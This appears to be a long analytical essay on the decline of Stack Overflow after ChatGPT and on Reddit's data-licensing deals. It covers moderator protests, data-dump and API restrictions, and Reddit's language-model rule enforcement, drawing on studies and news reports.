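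There are reasons for caution. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* dates the faster withdrawal to 2022, but ChatGPT was available only in the last month of that year, so earlier coding assistants or something else must explain any withdrawal before December. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found smaller losses among the heaviest posters than among people with moderate experience. They did find that experienced users cut their answers more than their questions, but they suggest this is simply because an answer gets less attention when fewer developers use the site.

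In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) reach what seems a more hopeful conclusion. They followed two groups of people, those who had mostly asked questions before ChatGPT and those who had mostly answered them. The habitual answerers answered less, while the habitual askers who remained active asked less and answered more, perhaps because a chatbot helped them write answers. Their answers did come to resemble ChatGPT's.

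The breakdown in the same paper makes the first finding much less encouraging. Among the habitual askers, 7,308 had answered at least one question in the year before the release, and 3,413 did so in the year after, as 4,506 stopped answering and only 611 started. Those who continued wrote almost as many answers each as before (2.75 on average, down from 2.77). The average rose largely because the people who had answered least quit. After the release, askers also accepted a smaller share of this group's answers and a larger share of those from habitual answerers.

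### Harder questions, and far fewer of them

Almost everyone who has studied the content agrees that the remaining questions are harder, though the early changes were small. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) compared the year around ChatGPT's release with the year before and found longer questions, longer code examples and more difficult problems. Six months after the release, the effect on question length was 6% of a standard deviation, which is much less than a 6% increase in length and too small for readers of the site to notice. *Engagement or Entanglement* also found more complex questions, along with fewer posts from less expert users, on a large question-and-answer site.

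*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions posted between November 2020 and November 2025. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% at the end of the period, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Basic questions disappeared mostly from common topics, where models had plenty of training data.

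The grading is a weak point. Four people graded 324 questions by hand and all agreed on only 124, so difficulty is evidently subjective. The model was checked against only those 124 questions, not the ones people disagreed about. A cruder measure, the number of branches and loops in the posted code, rose by only about 4.9% relative to its earlier trend. The questions have become harder, but the claim that more than half are advanced is less certain.

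It is unclear whether the harder questions are also better. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no real change in the votes posts received, while Xue and colleagues report a substantial rise in average question quality. Gutt has suggested that a better mix of questions could improve the data AI developers train on.

That is less comforting because the number of difficult questions also fell, though it may have held up for a few months. Neha Sharma and Simin Li counted a question as novel if its topic tags had never appeared together before. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that after ChatGPT came out, familiar questions fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. The increase in novel questions implies that there were about 43,000 a month beforehand (1,672 / 0.039). In December 2025 the site received at most 4,166 questions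 of any kind, so even if all of them were novel, the monthly number of novel questions had fallen by more than 90%.

### Before the chatbots

People who used Stack Overflow tend to give another explanation, that the site was unpleasant. Some evidence supports this. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation, though a lack of response isn't always hostile. By 2018 the company had admitted on its blog that the site wasn't very welcoming. Slashdot dates the decline to 2014, when moderators became more efficient and closed more questions, and many commenters on its report say they tried to contribute once or twice and gave up.

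The dates only partly support the idea that stricter closing of questions from 2014 drove people away. March 2014 was the month with the most questions, but 2016 was the year with the most, and the annual total stayed above two million until 2017. If it did, either the effect took several years to show or the growing number of programmers hid it.

The other old explanation is saturation. After a decade, the site had answered most of the common questions about established languages, and a search usually found the answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mention an estimate that only about 3% of posts are duplicates, but this is weak evidence against saturation, since a programmer who finds an old answer doesn't post a duplicate. Saturation would also explain why people kept reading the site while asking fewer questions.

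Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. By Cornelißen's figures, the site received 109,120 questions in November 2022, 47% fewer than in March 2014. Nearly half of the total drop in monthly questions had already happened when ChatGPT came out on November 30.

Neither rude moderators nor a shrinking supply of new questions explains the sharp drop after ChatGPT's release. From 2016 to 2022, weekly posts fell by roughly 7,000 each year. In the six months after the release, they fell by about 20,000, almost six times the earlier pace. Moderators' behavior and the supply of new questions did not change that abruptly in December 2022. Nor would either explain why the Russian-language site, which works in much the same way, held up better.

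Stack Overflow's unfriendliness probably made its losses to ChatGPT worse. Programmers who dreaded having a question closed had put up with it because they had nowhere better to ask until ChatGPT arrived. The studies count these programmers as lost to ChatGPT, which is correct in the sense that they would otherwise have stayed, but a friendlier site might have kept them. In the upvote experiment, a single anonymous upvote made people more likely to return, and first-time posters responded as strongly as everyone else. The experiment didn't test the effect of a downvote or a closed question, but newcomers probably notice those too.

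### What the licensing deals can and cannot explain

The 2024 licensing deals came too late to have caused the 41% drop in questions in 2023. The drop is explained fairly well by people turning to chatbots instead and by a decline that had already begun. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, a steep rate because 2020 was a pandemic peak. At that rate, there would have been about 1.14 million questions in 2023, and the actual number was 31% lower. In the causal studies, the estimated drop due to ChatGPT was about a quarter by spring 2023 and still growing.

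Contributors could have objected to the use of their posts as training data before any licensing contract was signed, because they could already work out that ChatGPT had learned from Stack Overflow. Some may have stopped posting in early 2023 for that reason. But such a boycott should mostly involve people who write answers, since someone with a broken program who withholds a question goes without help. A boycott also doesn't explain why easy questions would disappear first.

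The falls after 2023 are harder to assign. The table compares the actual totals with what two simple assumptions would have produced.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline of 15% a year, as in 2020–2022 | 1,136,000 | 965,000 | 821,000 |
| Decline of 41% a year, as in 2023 | | 465,000 | 275,000 |
| Actual | 788,512 | 398,648 | 108,981 |

The 2024 question total was 14% below what a repeat of the 2023 decline would have produced (second row), and the 2025 total was 60% below. The decline accelerated, and the deals are a possible cause only because of their timing.

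Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarises the site's developer surveys, in which 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The tools also improved, and many are now built into the program where people write code, which, as Huxiu notes, removes the step of asking a question. The decline also reinforces itself. Burtch and colleagues found that the quality of answers fell as people left, and slower, worse answers give the next person less reason to ask.

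The timing of the acceleration suggests that it was not a direct reaction to the deals. Contributors who objected should have reacted when they heard the news in 2024, but the fall steepened most in 2025. The deals could still have had an indirect effect. If they drove away some of the people who wrote good answers, the askers might have followed a year later, even without knowing about the deals.

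No study has separated these causes, and the method that worked for early 2023 no longer does. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their comparison because capable models had since become available in Russia and China and had got much better at mathematics, so there were no unaffected sites left to compare with. Han and colleagues follow the count to November 2025 and put it about 80% below its earlier trend. But they compare Stack Overflow only with its own past, so their figure combines the effects of everything that happened after November 2022, including the deals.

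The number of questions is also a poor measure of how users reacted to licensing deals. If a few hundred prolific experts left in protest, the number of questions would barely change that month, because these experts ask few questions. Their reaction would show up in answers, edits and deleted posts.

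## Stack Overflow: the licensing deals, the protests and the moderators

Contributors to Stack Overflow protested twice. In June 2023, when the company had no licensing deal, moderators stopped work over a rule about AI-written answers and got much of what they asked for. In May 2024, after the company had sold OpenAI access to the archive, some users deleted or defaced their own posts. Most of those who deleted posts had them restored and their accounts suspended.

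### A ban on AI answers

Soon after ChatGPT came out, moderators noticed a surge of poor answers that newcomers had copied from it, often to collect reputation points quickly. The moderators banned AI-written answers before the end of 2022. The ban was popular. According to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), its announcement received a net 5,249 upvotes, the highest score ever on the network's policy forum.

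The company then limited how moderators could enforce it, in a private instruction that *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) dates to May 29, 2023. The next day the company published a different policy, and moderators were not free to reveal how the two differed. The company thought moderators relied on AI detectors and were driving away newcomers who had used AI to help them write. Moderators replied that they mostly went by telltale signs in the posts. It was unclear how well they could identify AI-written posts this way, and the eventual settlement provided for an experiment to test it.

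The ban mattered for training data as well as for readers. AI developers want Stack Overflow's answers because people wrote and checked them, so volunteers who removed chatbot answers were protecting the value of an archive the company would soon sell.

### The strike and its settlement

The strike began on June 5, 2023, with an open letter. Scholtz and colleagues count 125 moderators among the signatories, a little under a quarter of the network's 541 moderators that August. Ordinary users and former employees joined them. The strikers stopped closing questions and handling flags, which are users' reports of bad posts. Scholtz and colleagues found that fewer questions were closed during the strike, and a moderator's screenshot from the time shows a backlog of flags.

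A strike by a minority could still be disruptive, because moderators' work is very unevenly spread. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that a five-day stoppage would be far more manageable on a small site than on Stack Overflow, where the queues would fill up immediately. *Reshaping platform governmentality*, another study of the strike, reports that moderators used the platform's own features to resist the policy and mobilise other users.

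Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. They conclude that the AI rule set off the strike but that the anger behind it began earlier. Many people traced it to 2019, when the company dismissed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear reason, and several others resigned in protest. A former moderator said that the same AI problem in 2015 probably wouldn't have led to a strike. Only 14 of the 195 people contacted took part, and the interviews began a year after the strike ended, so hindsight may have shaped their accounts. But people were already citing the 2019 case in public comments during the strike.

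Three elected strikers and three company employees negotiated for several weeks and announced an agreement on August 2. Moderators could again remove a post as AI-generated if it showed one sign that almost never occurs in human writing, or several weaker signs. They also won at least seven business days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network. The company agreed not to issue private orders to act against users' posts unless a public policy supported the orders.

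The strike ended on August 7, after moderators voted 50 to 0 in a poll to end it. The settlement also outlined a way for moderators to rule that the company had broken its agreement with them. Under the provisional numbers, at least 20% of all moderators, or 108 people, would have to vote, and 90% of those voting would have to agree. The required turnout is more than twice the number who took part in the poll to end the strike.

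### The missing data dump

Two days into the strike, a user asked why the quarterly data dump was late. The company had published the dump, a free copy of the network's public posts, since 2009, most recently through the Internet Archive. Researchers use it, and so do projects that supply the site's answers to people without internet access, such as prisoners. Co-founder Joel Spolsky had also said on the company's podcast that if Stack Overflow ever turned into an "evil site", anyone could use the latest copy to start a clean one.

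Stack Overflow had stopped the dump deliberately. AMtwo, a former database engineer at the company, later published part of a conversation from March 28, 2023, in which the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had the upload switched off. AMtwo warned that somebody would notice and suggested explaining the change first. The company gave no explanation, and in May it laid off 58 people, including AMtwo. AMtwo therefore had a reason to be angry, but the company confirmed the main point of the account. DevClass quotes Stack Overflow's chief technology officer as saying that the aim was to stop companies that build language models from misusing the data.

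That same spring, Chandrasekar told Wired that AI developers should pay community platforms, which could reinvest the money in their communities, according to *Reddit and Stack Overflow ask AI devs to pay for data*. So the company was closing a free route to its content at about the time it started asking for payment. The closure seems to have angered people more than the plan to charge. A former moderator and community manager told Wu and colleagues that many contributors understood the commercial side, but that keeping the data from researchers and future users was "a big violation".

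The strikers added the dump's return to their demands. The company restored it within ten days. As part of the August settlement, it also publicly committed to keeping the dump, the API and the Data Explorer free for the community.

Less than a year later, the company changed the terms of its data dump. Heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024) reported that from July 2024 the company stopped sending the dump to the Internet Archive and offered it only to logged-in users. They must accept that the file is for their own use and for projects that don't include training a large language model. If they pass it on for that purpose, the company may refuse them future downloads. Stack Exchange's help page *Data dumps* describes a separate download for each site, with a box to tick.

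Users objected that CC BY-SA allows commercial use and bars anyone who shares a work from adding restrictions. The company has a possible defence, since it threatens only to withhold new files and contributors also grant it a separate licence with fewer conditions. But AMtwo argues that the company's own terms of service require it to release the data dump under CC BY-SA. If so, the separate licence would not help the company.

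The restriction is easy to get round. Volunteers have gone on uploading the collection to the Internet Archive, and Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) contains 91.6 gigabytes of it. The tick-box mainly adds more clicking for a student who wants all the sites. It may still have some commercial value, because a large AI company with lawyers might rather pay than rely on an unofficial copy.

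In late 2024, Stack Exchange also began telling web crawlers to stay out unless they were on a list of verified bots kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It said it did this because scraping had grown by a million requests a day over the previous year. Handling those extra requests costs a site money, whether or not it also has data to sell.

### Google, OpenAI and who gets the credit

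Google's deal came in February 2024 and OpenAI's on May 6. OpenAI gets continuous access to the public posts through OverflowAPI, a subscription service for companies that train models. Stack Overflow (2024) announced the OpenAI deal on Meta Stack Exchange, the policy forum, and called such partnerships "another revenue stream for us", similar to advertising.

One moderator complained in the replies that moderators had received no advance notice. Another user thought this broke the previous summer's agreement, but others pointed out that a commercial contract is not a moderation policy. The strike had won moderators a say in the rules they enforced, but not in the sale of the archive.

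In the most popular reply, a user asked whether ChatGPT would credit Stack Overflow in general, the particular post or the person who wrote it, and whether it would comply with CC BY-SA. The company had already stated in *Defining socially responsible AI* (Stack Overflow, 2024) that products built on models that use its public data must credit the most relevant posts behind an answer. In its press release (Stack Overflow, 2024), it made a vaguer promise of attribution "to the Stack Overflow community", which might mean no more than the site's name.

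Stack Overflow's rule requires credit for the posts most relevant to an answer, which a chatbot can find and link to. Many contributors think CC BY-SA also requires credit for everyone whose posts helped train the model, and some think it obliges OpenAI to release its models under the same licence. Both claims depend on whether training needs permission under copyright law.

The company may also have sold the posts under the separate licence that users grant it, without the CC BY-SA conditions. One contributor assumed it had, because OpenAI seemed unlikely to accept those conditions. Credit would then depend on the contract with OpenAI, which the company could enforce and an uncredited author couldn't. However, a contract can require links even where copyright law doesn't, so contributors may get more credit than the public licence could have given them. The announcements don't give the contract's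 wording, so contributors can't check what it requires.

Stack Overflow wrote in *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) that partners pay for a subscription and must retrain their models without the data if they lose access. If the contracts include this term, the company can withdraw posts from a model, which the people who wrote them cannot do. Retraining would be expensive for the partner and hard for an outsider to verify. A former partner might also argue that it could keep using the posts under CC BY-SA, as anyone else can.

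### Why deleting answers had little effect

After the OpenAI deal, some contributors said they would stop posting or move to Codidact, a similar non-profit site. Others defaced their own posts. Scholtz and colleagues show one user removing 1,192 characters from a post and another replacing text with a string of h's. Some people changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI. The protesters named the deals as their reason, so these were clearly responses to licensing.

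ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reported that the suspensions followed quickly. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* describes the case of Ben, a designer at Epic Games. Another user received a seven-day suspension. A moderator elsewhere in the network wrote that staff had told them to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, without a warning, because undoing mass deletions takes so long. The site had suspended people for this for years, so the penalty wasn't created for opponents of OpenAI, though it must have felt that way to them.

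Nicholas Vincent and his co-authors use the term data leverage for the power people have over a company because its technology depends on their data. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. They can also poison it by supplying misleading material, or give it to a competitor. Contributors to Stack Overflow tried all three on a small scale by deleting content, posting gibberish and moving to Codidact.

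The deletions had little effect because the company didn't need the authors' cooperation to keep the posts. The site stores earlier versions, which a moderator can restore, and the separate licence covers posts even after their author has removed them. Copies of the dump were already in circulation, and developers had trained models on the posts years before. Closing an account leaves the answers in place but removes the author's name, which works against anyone protesting about a lack of credit.

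A deletion campaign would also have had to be enormous to succeed. If a thousand people had each permanently removed 500 answers, the site would have lost half a million answers, only 1.4% of its roughly 36 million. If the same people had each been writing 50 new answers a year and stopped, the site would have lost 50,000 a year. It received fewer than 400,000 questions in 2024, so this would have been a serious loss, and moderators could not have undone it by restoring posts.

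This is also why the moderators had more leverage in 2023. They withheld work that the company needed every day and had no backup for. Scraping and retraining can't replace that work either.

Leaving for another site could be more effective than deletion, but only if enough people go to the same place. Codidact began attracting people after the 2019 dispute, and some who had used both sites left Stack Exchange for good during the 2023 strike. Others told Wu and colleagues that Codidact was too small to replace what they had, and one former moderator said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

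### Measuring the reaction in May 2024

Scholtz and colleagues found a spike in moderator rollbacks, which restore an earlier version of a post, after the OpenAI announcement. They suggest that the spike could reflect the defaced posts, and the timing fits. But rollbacks count repairs, so the spike doesn't measure how many contributors left or how many new answers the site lost. One person who defaces 300 answers can cause as many rollbacks as 300 people who deface one each, and someone who quietly stops answering causes none. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the deal.

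Votes on the company's announcements give another rough measure. Scholtz and colleagues report the views and net scores of four posts about AI initiatives. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Post | Views | Net score | Net downvotes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 | 9.8 |
| ChatGPT API integration | 23,820 | −216 | 9.1 |
| Google deal | 25,520 | −459 | 18.0 |
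| OpenAI deal | 56,117 | −1,065 | 19.0 |

The OpenAI announcement has more than twice as many net downvotes as the Google one, but also more than twice as many views. Per view, the two deals were about equally unpopular, and roughly twice as unpopular as the other two posts. So contributors seem to have objected to the deals in particular, as well as disliking the company's AI plans in general. The comparison is crude, because many visitors can't vote (downvoting requires 125 reputation points) and the OpenAI news probably brought in more outsiders.

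In a study published in IEEE Software, Scholtz and colleagues followed the community from April 2023 to July 2025 and found 328 responses to the four posts. They closely analysed 81 responses from users with more than 1,000 reputation points, who make up about 9% of active users. These users raised five concerns: credit, compensation, control over their own work, trust in the company and representation in its decisions. Their views were 98% negative on credit, 99% on compensation and 84% on control. None of their views on trust or representation were positive.

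These percentages leave out neutral responses, and people who don't mind a deal have little reason to write about it. The percentages describe the experienced users who spoke up, and the researchers say their approach can't establish cause and effect across the site. Those users matter disproportionately because they write and check much of what the company sells. Even among the replies to Stack Overflow, one contributor didn't care if the company made a lot of money from the answers, as long as they stayed public. The former community manager told Wu and colleagues something similar about the dump.

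The wish for payment is harder to interpret. One comment with a net score of 104 said the authors should receive a share because they had written and curated the content. Many of them had contributed unpaid for years and had never asked for money. They may be objecting to the unfairness of someone else now being paid, and a few dollars each might not resolve that.

### The company's case, and the redesign

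Stack Overflow says contributors get three things from licensing: their work survives and stays open, they receive credit, and the revenue goes into the platforms and tools they use. The first is the easiest to defend, because a site with few new questions and no income from its archive might close, and then nobody would pay to keep the answers online.

The claim about money is harder to check. The deal announcements don't include prices or the amount that will go to the public site. Contributors have seen the company spend on AI products, while a former community manager complained to Wu and colleagues that the community's own tools went years without needed improvements.

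In ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), Chandrasekar argues more broadly that the number of questions no longer measures what the company does. He prefers to measure "reach, trust, attribution, and influence", and says many developers use Stack Overflow's knowledge through its partners' products without realising it. The partners now include Microsoft as well as Google and OpenAI. This is true, but developers who don't realise where an answer came from won't thank the person who wrote it.

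The company also sells employers a private version of its software, where staff answer one another's questions. Stack Overflow said it had more than 15,000 organisations as customers in May 2024, and Chandrasekar told ITPro that engineering teams at over 25,000 now use it. Neither figure shows revenue, but if this business grows while the public site shrinks, the company will depend less on its volunteers, and another strike would give them less leverage than they had in 2023. Licensing still needs them to supply new material, though PPC Land argues that too few questions now arrive to have much value as a data product.

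In February 2026 the company opened a test version of a redesigned site and introduced a new logo. Chandrasekar says it is moving towards kinds of content "that generate more conversation". This is a big change for a site whose moderators spent years closing questions that invited discussion. Discussion might give people a reason to come back that a chatbot can't easily replace, as it seems to have done on Reddit's programming forums. But discussions are harder to check than answers, so the company would have to persuade AI developers to pay for a different kind of data.

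## Reddit: selling the archive, closing free access and changing moderators' tools

Reddit earned $895 million in revenue between July and September 2026, including $847 million from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*). The remaining $48 million is "other revenue", which includes data licensing. Licensing therefore provides at most about a twentieth of Reddit's revenue, and with a quarterly profit of $283 million, the company could lose every AI customer and still be very profitable. Yet since 2023 it has repeatedly closed free routes to its content, usually blaming scrapers. Volunteer moderators' tools depended on several of these routes.

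### Less than a cent per post

Before it floated on the stock market in March 2024, Reddit disclosed licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. That works out at $68 million to $102 million a year. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year. The $203 million doesn't include the OpenAI deal, which came two months after the flotation. Neither company announced a price for that deal.

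Reddit includes licensing in "other revenue", which also covers sources such as paid memberships, so the figures below are an upper limit on licensing revenue. The business site Quartz treats all $39 million of other revenue for early 2026 as data licensing, which slightly overstates the amount.

| Quarter | Total revenue | Other revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $585m | $36m | 6.2% |
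| October–December 2025 | $726m | $36m | 5.0% |
| January–March 2026 | $663m | $39m | 5.9% |
| April–June 2026 | $805m | $43m | 5.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $895m | $48m | 5.4% |

Reddit (2025) reports that its other revenue grew by 7% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. It grew by 35% in the following year. Advertising grew faster, so other revenue has not become a bigger part of the business.

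Other revenue for the last four quarters comes to about $166 million. Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, so the yearly income per item is:

$166 million / 27 billion = $0.006

That is about six-tenths of a cent per comment, and Google's $60 million comes to about two-tenths. If Reddit divided the larger amount equally among all comments, someone who had written 5,000 would get $31 a year. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a reward this small can do more harm than good.

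The average probably understates the value of new posts, since buyers pay partly for a live feed. But if a tenth of the archive was less than a year old and buyers paid only for those posts, each one would still bring in only about 6 cents.

Investors seem to care about licensing more than these sums would justify. In July 2026 Reddit's shares fell 9% after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had discussed ending Google's access for AI training. They fell 21% after the next results. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributed that drop to the absence of new licensing agreements, but PPC Land attributed it to fears about search traffic, so the cause is disputed. Still, executives who hope to sign bigger contracts have a reason to restrict access to the archive, even though licensing income is small today.

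### The API price and the 2023 protest

For about fifteen years, developers could use Reddit's API without paying. In April 2023 the company announced that heavy users would have to pay, and Huffman told the New York Times that Reddit had no need to give its data free to some of the world's largest companies. He had AI developers in mind, but the price also applied to independent apps for reading Reddit. It came to $0.24 per thousand requests. Apollo, a popular iPhone app, made about 7 billion requests a month:

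7 million × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month

Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, could not afford $20 million a year for access to Reddit's data and closed the app on June 30. Many moderators had used apps like Apollo because they found Reddit's own tools clumsy, especially on a phone. From June 12, more than 8,000 communities went private or stopped accepting posts, most for two days.

Reddit exempted moderation bots and some non-commercial apps for disabled users, but it did not change the price. It told moderators who kept their communities closed that it could replace them, and it removed some teams. Stack Overflow's strikers, who won a settlement that summer, had withheld work that the company couldn't easily replace. Reddit's protesters mainly closed their communities' pages, which the company could reopen once it found new moderators.

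The protest came about seven months before Reddit signed the contracts it disclosed in 2024, so the protesters were reacting to an access restriction, not a sale. Reddit's wish to charge AI developers was a reason for both.

Pushshift, an archive of most public Reddit posts that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, had already lost its access in May. Reddit said Pushshift had broken the API's terms. Researchers studied the archived posts, and moderators used them to look up what a user had posted and then deleted. Moderators regained access that summer, but only with Reddit's approval and only for moderation. Researchers lost one of the main sources for work on online communities.

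Reddit's audience figures are a poor guide to how much lasting damage all this did. Burtch and colleagues found that posting on Reddit's programming forums had held up after ChatGPT's release, so the company entered the dispute with at least some of its contributors still active. Daily visitors grew from 116 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 130 million a year later, but *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that nearly 59% of them were logged out. People have to log in to post, vote or moderate, so the number of contributors could fall for years while the number of visitors rises.

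Some people did leave Reddit or use it less. In the comments on Tsai's *Reddit to Remove RSS* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the latest closures, one person says they stopped using Reddit when Apollo closed. Another says they used to read it several times a day and now visit every few weeks. These commenters may not be typical, because they still cared enough about Reddit to complain about it three years later, and many of the blog's readers like independent apps.

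Reddit has since barred anyone from moderating more than five communities with over 100,000 monthly visitors each (Harding, 2025, *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*). Reddit said the cap affected 0.1% of active moderators and would bring in more varied perspectives, while one moderator predicted it would "break the site". Though few, the affected moderators look after the most heavily used forums. The cap also makes it harder for a few moderators to close many large communities at once, whether or not Reddit intended that.

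### One route after another

| Date | Route | What Reddit did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Web crawlers | Disallowed all of them in robots.txt |
| August 2025 | Internet Archive | Blocked copies of everything except the homepage |
| July 2026 | Old Reddit | Began to require a login |
| November 2026 | RSS feeds | Ended support |
| January to March 2027 | Public API | Plans to remove access in stages |

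The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Willison noted that since Reddit blocked it, it can record which posts were on Reddit's homepage on a given day, but not the discussions below them. Reddit said that AI companies had been taking its content from the Archive's copies. It also wanted the Archive to respect users' deletions, which helps people who regret a comment. But if Reddit or a moderator removes a discussion, the public may have no record of it.

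Old Reddit is the site's earlier desktop design, which many long-standing moderators prefer. In a changelog reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), the company called the logged-out version of old Reddit a significant source of scraping. From July, everyone had to log in to use it. In September, Reddit announced that it would limit access to people who had used the old design in the previous six months, so most current users will keep access but hardly any new users will get it.

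RSS is an older and simpler technology in which a site lists its newest posts in a file, called a feed, that programs fetch regularly to check for changes. Moderators used feeds to send new posts to a chat channel or reading list instead of repeatedly checking the site. In May 2026, Reddit asked moderators how they used the feeds, and by June it was limiting how often programs could fetch them. On September 30, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit ends support for RSS feeds* that both the feeds and free API access would end. The feeds stopped on November 13.

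Reddit recommended that moderators use an app that sends alerts to Discord, a separate chat service. It said people following communities they don't moderate would have no replacement. The developer Jeff Johnson, whom Tsai quotes, planned to stop using Reddit and close the support forum he ran there for his own software. He thought it was absurd to need a competing social network to keep up with Reddit. A commenter quoted in *Reddit is ending RSS support* (Downes, 2026) objected that technical people lose a lot when a control panel replaces plain text that their own programs can read.

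The closure affected some people more than others. Feedly, a commercial news reader, fetches Reddit posts through the API and expected to keep doing so, according to another developer in Tsai's collection. Volunteers running small scripts had no such arrangement.

### Is it about scraping?

Open RSS, a non-profit that promotes feeds, accepts that the problem is partly real. Its essay *Go easy on the feeds, Reddit* concedes that many feed readers check for new posts far more often than they need to, and that badly built moderation tools do the same. Open RSS recommends caching, which means saving a copy of the feed so that the server doesn't have to generate it each time, and limiting how often a program can request it. Johnson similarly argued that Reddit could have tightened its existing limits if they were too loose.

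Rate limits work less well against a determined scraper than against a careless one. A site that doesn't require a login mostly recognises visitors by their internet address. If it allows each address one request a minute, a scraper with 10,000 addresses can make 14.4 million requests a day. Requiring an account makes this harder, because the scraper needs thousands of convincing accounts.

Server load can't explain why Reddit blocked the Internet Archive, because a company that scrapes the Wayback Machine puts the load on the Archive's servers. Reddit does lose control over who gets the posts, and perhaps a customer. Load alone also wouldn't require Reddit to end slow, occasional access. Stack Overflow worries about scraping too, but it still offers a downloadable copy of its archive, with conditions.

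Reddit is open about its commercial motive. Blocking scrapers largely amounts to protecting the price of its data. Huffman told Fischer that the company wanted to stop bots from scraping its "proprietary data", and Reddit said it would keep licensing content and rely on those agreements to set terms for how the content is used.

Critics tend to point to advertising rather than scraping. On the day the RSS feeds ended, Downes (2026), in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, said scraping was almost certainly not the real reason and cited Huffman's statement that the app and logged-in users bring in more than 80% of revenue. Huffman had given three reasons for moving people to a login: a better experience, more effective ads and less scraping. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, found only two of them believable, and added that Reddit wasn't acting out of respect for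 users' contributions and wouldn't pay users for them.

Reddit's revenue supports the critics who blame advertising. Ads bring in almost eighteen times as much as everything else, and someone reading Reddit through a feed or an independent app sees few or none of them. Advertising probably mattered more than licensing in the decisions about apps and feeds, and Reddit might well have closed some of these routes even if nobody had wanted its posts for AI training. But few people read Reddit through the Wayback Machine for fun, so advertising doesn't explain the Archive block very well, and licensing probably mattered most there.

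### Bots move to Reddit's own platform

Bots do much of the routine work of moderation. They are small programs, written by moderators or their friends, that spot repeat offenders, post reminders or keep records. Most use the public API and run on the author's own computer or a rented server. Reddit now wants them to run on its Developer Platform, also called Devvit. The company stopped accepting new requests for access to the public API on October 31, 2026, will begin cutting off unregistered apps on January 12, and plans to end the remaining access in March.

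Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* that developers had registered 14,000 apps by early October, and asks whether Devvit can absorb years of moderation code written in Python. Reddit set up a $1 million fund to help developers move to Devvit. Split equally among the registered apps, the fund would provide about $71 each, enough for about an hour of a programmer's time. Not all of them will apply, and some bots are trivial to rewrite, but rewriting a complicated one will mostly be another unpaid contribution.

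Some bots have nobody to rewrite them. Reddit asked moderators to get in touch if they didn't know who maintained a bot their community relied on. A bot that has kept running for years after its author lost interest will stop in March unless someone notices in time.

The change means moderators no longer need to run a server, and Reddit can vouch for the apps it hosts. But it also makes moderators more dependent on the company. A bot on a moderator's own machine can combine Reddit posts with outside records, and its author can adapt it for another site, while a bot on Devvit can do only what Reddit allows there. If moderators come into conflict with Reddit again, they will have fewer tools that they control.

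### Rules that an AI enforces

Reddit is also replacing part of Automod, the program that has enforced communities' rules for years. Moderators give it conditions such as "if the account is less than three days old and the post contains a link, hold it for review". When a rule depends on what a post means, the moderator has to guess which words people will use. A health forum that bans requests for diagnosis might list "diagnose" and "rash". Automod would hold back a joke about a rash decision and let through "what is this thing on my arm?"

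The replacement, Rules Hub, uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a rule (The Next Web, *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent*, 2026). Moderators choose which rules it enforces and whether it removes posts or sends them to a queue. They can try a rule on sample posts first and check a log afterwards. Reddit tested it in about 700 communities, offered it to new ones in August 2026, and in September added communities that had no Automod rules. Reddit has promised not to change existing set-ups until moderators have helped test the replacements, and Automod's other functions will stay.

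This should help small teams who never learned Automod's syntax. But Automod's mistakes are easy to trace, because a moderator can read the condition and see which word triggered it, while a language model's behaviour can change without anyone editing the rule. Reddit wrote in its September changelog that better models could cause some rules that had been off to be turned on, and promised to contact affected communities first.

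Social Media Today warns that moderators may make more mistakes as they move further from the individual posts, though Reddit says it will keep a high level of human oversight. An invented example shows how much that oversight has to do. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments a day, of which 200 break a rule. The model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Comments | Flagged |
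|---|---|---|
| Break a rule | 200 | 180 |
| Acceptable | 9,800 | 98 |

Even with an error rate of 1%, more than a third of the flagged comments are acceptable, and a moderator has to pick them out. The Next Web cites Wharton research that found people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. If moderators did the same here, the forum would lose about 78 acceptable comments every day, and some of their authors would not come back.

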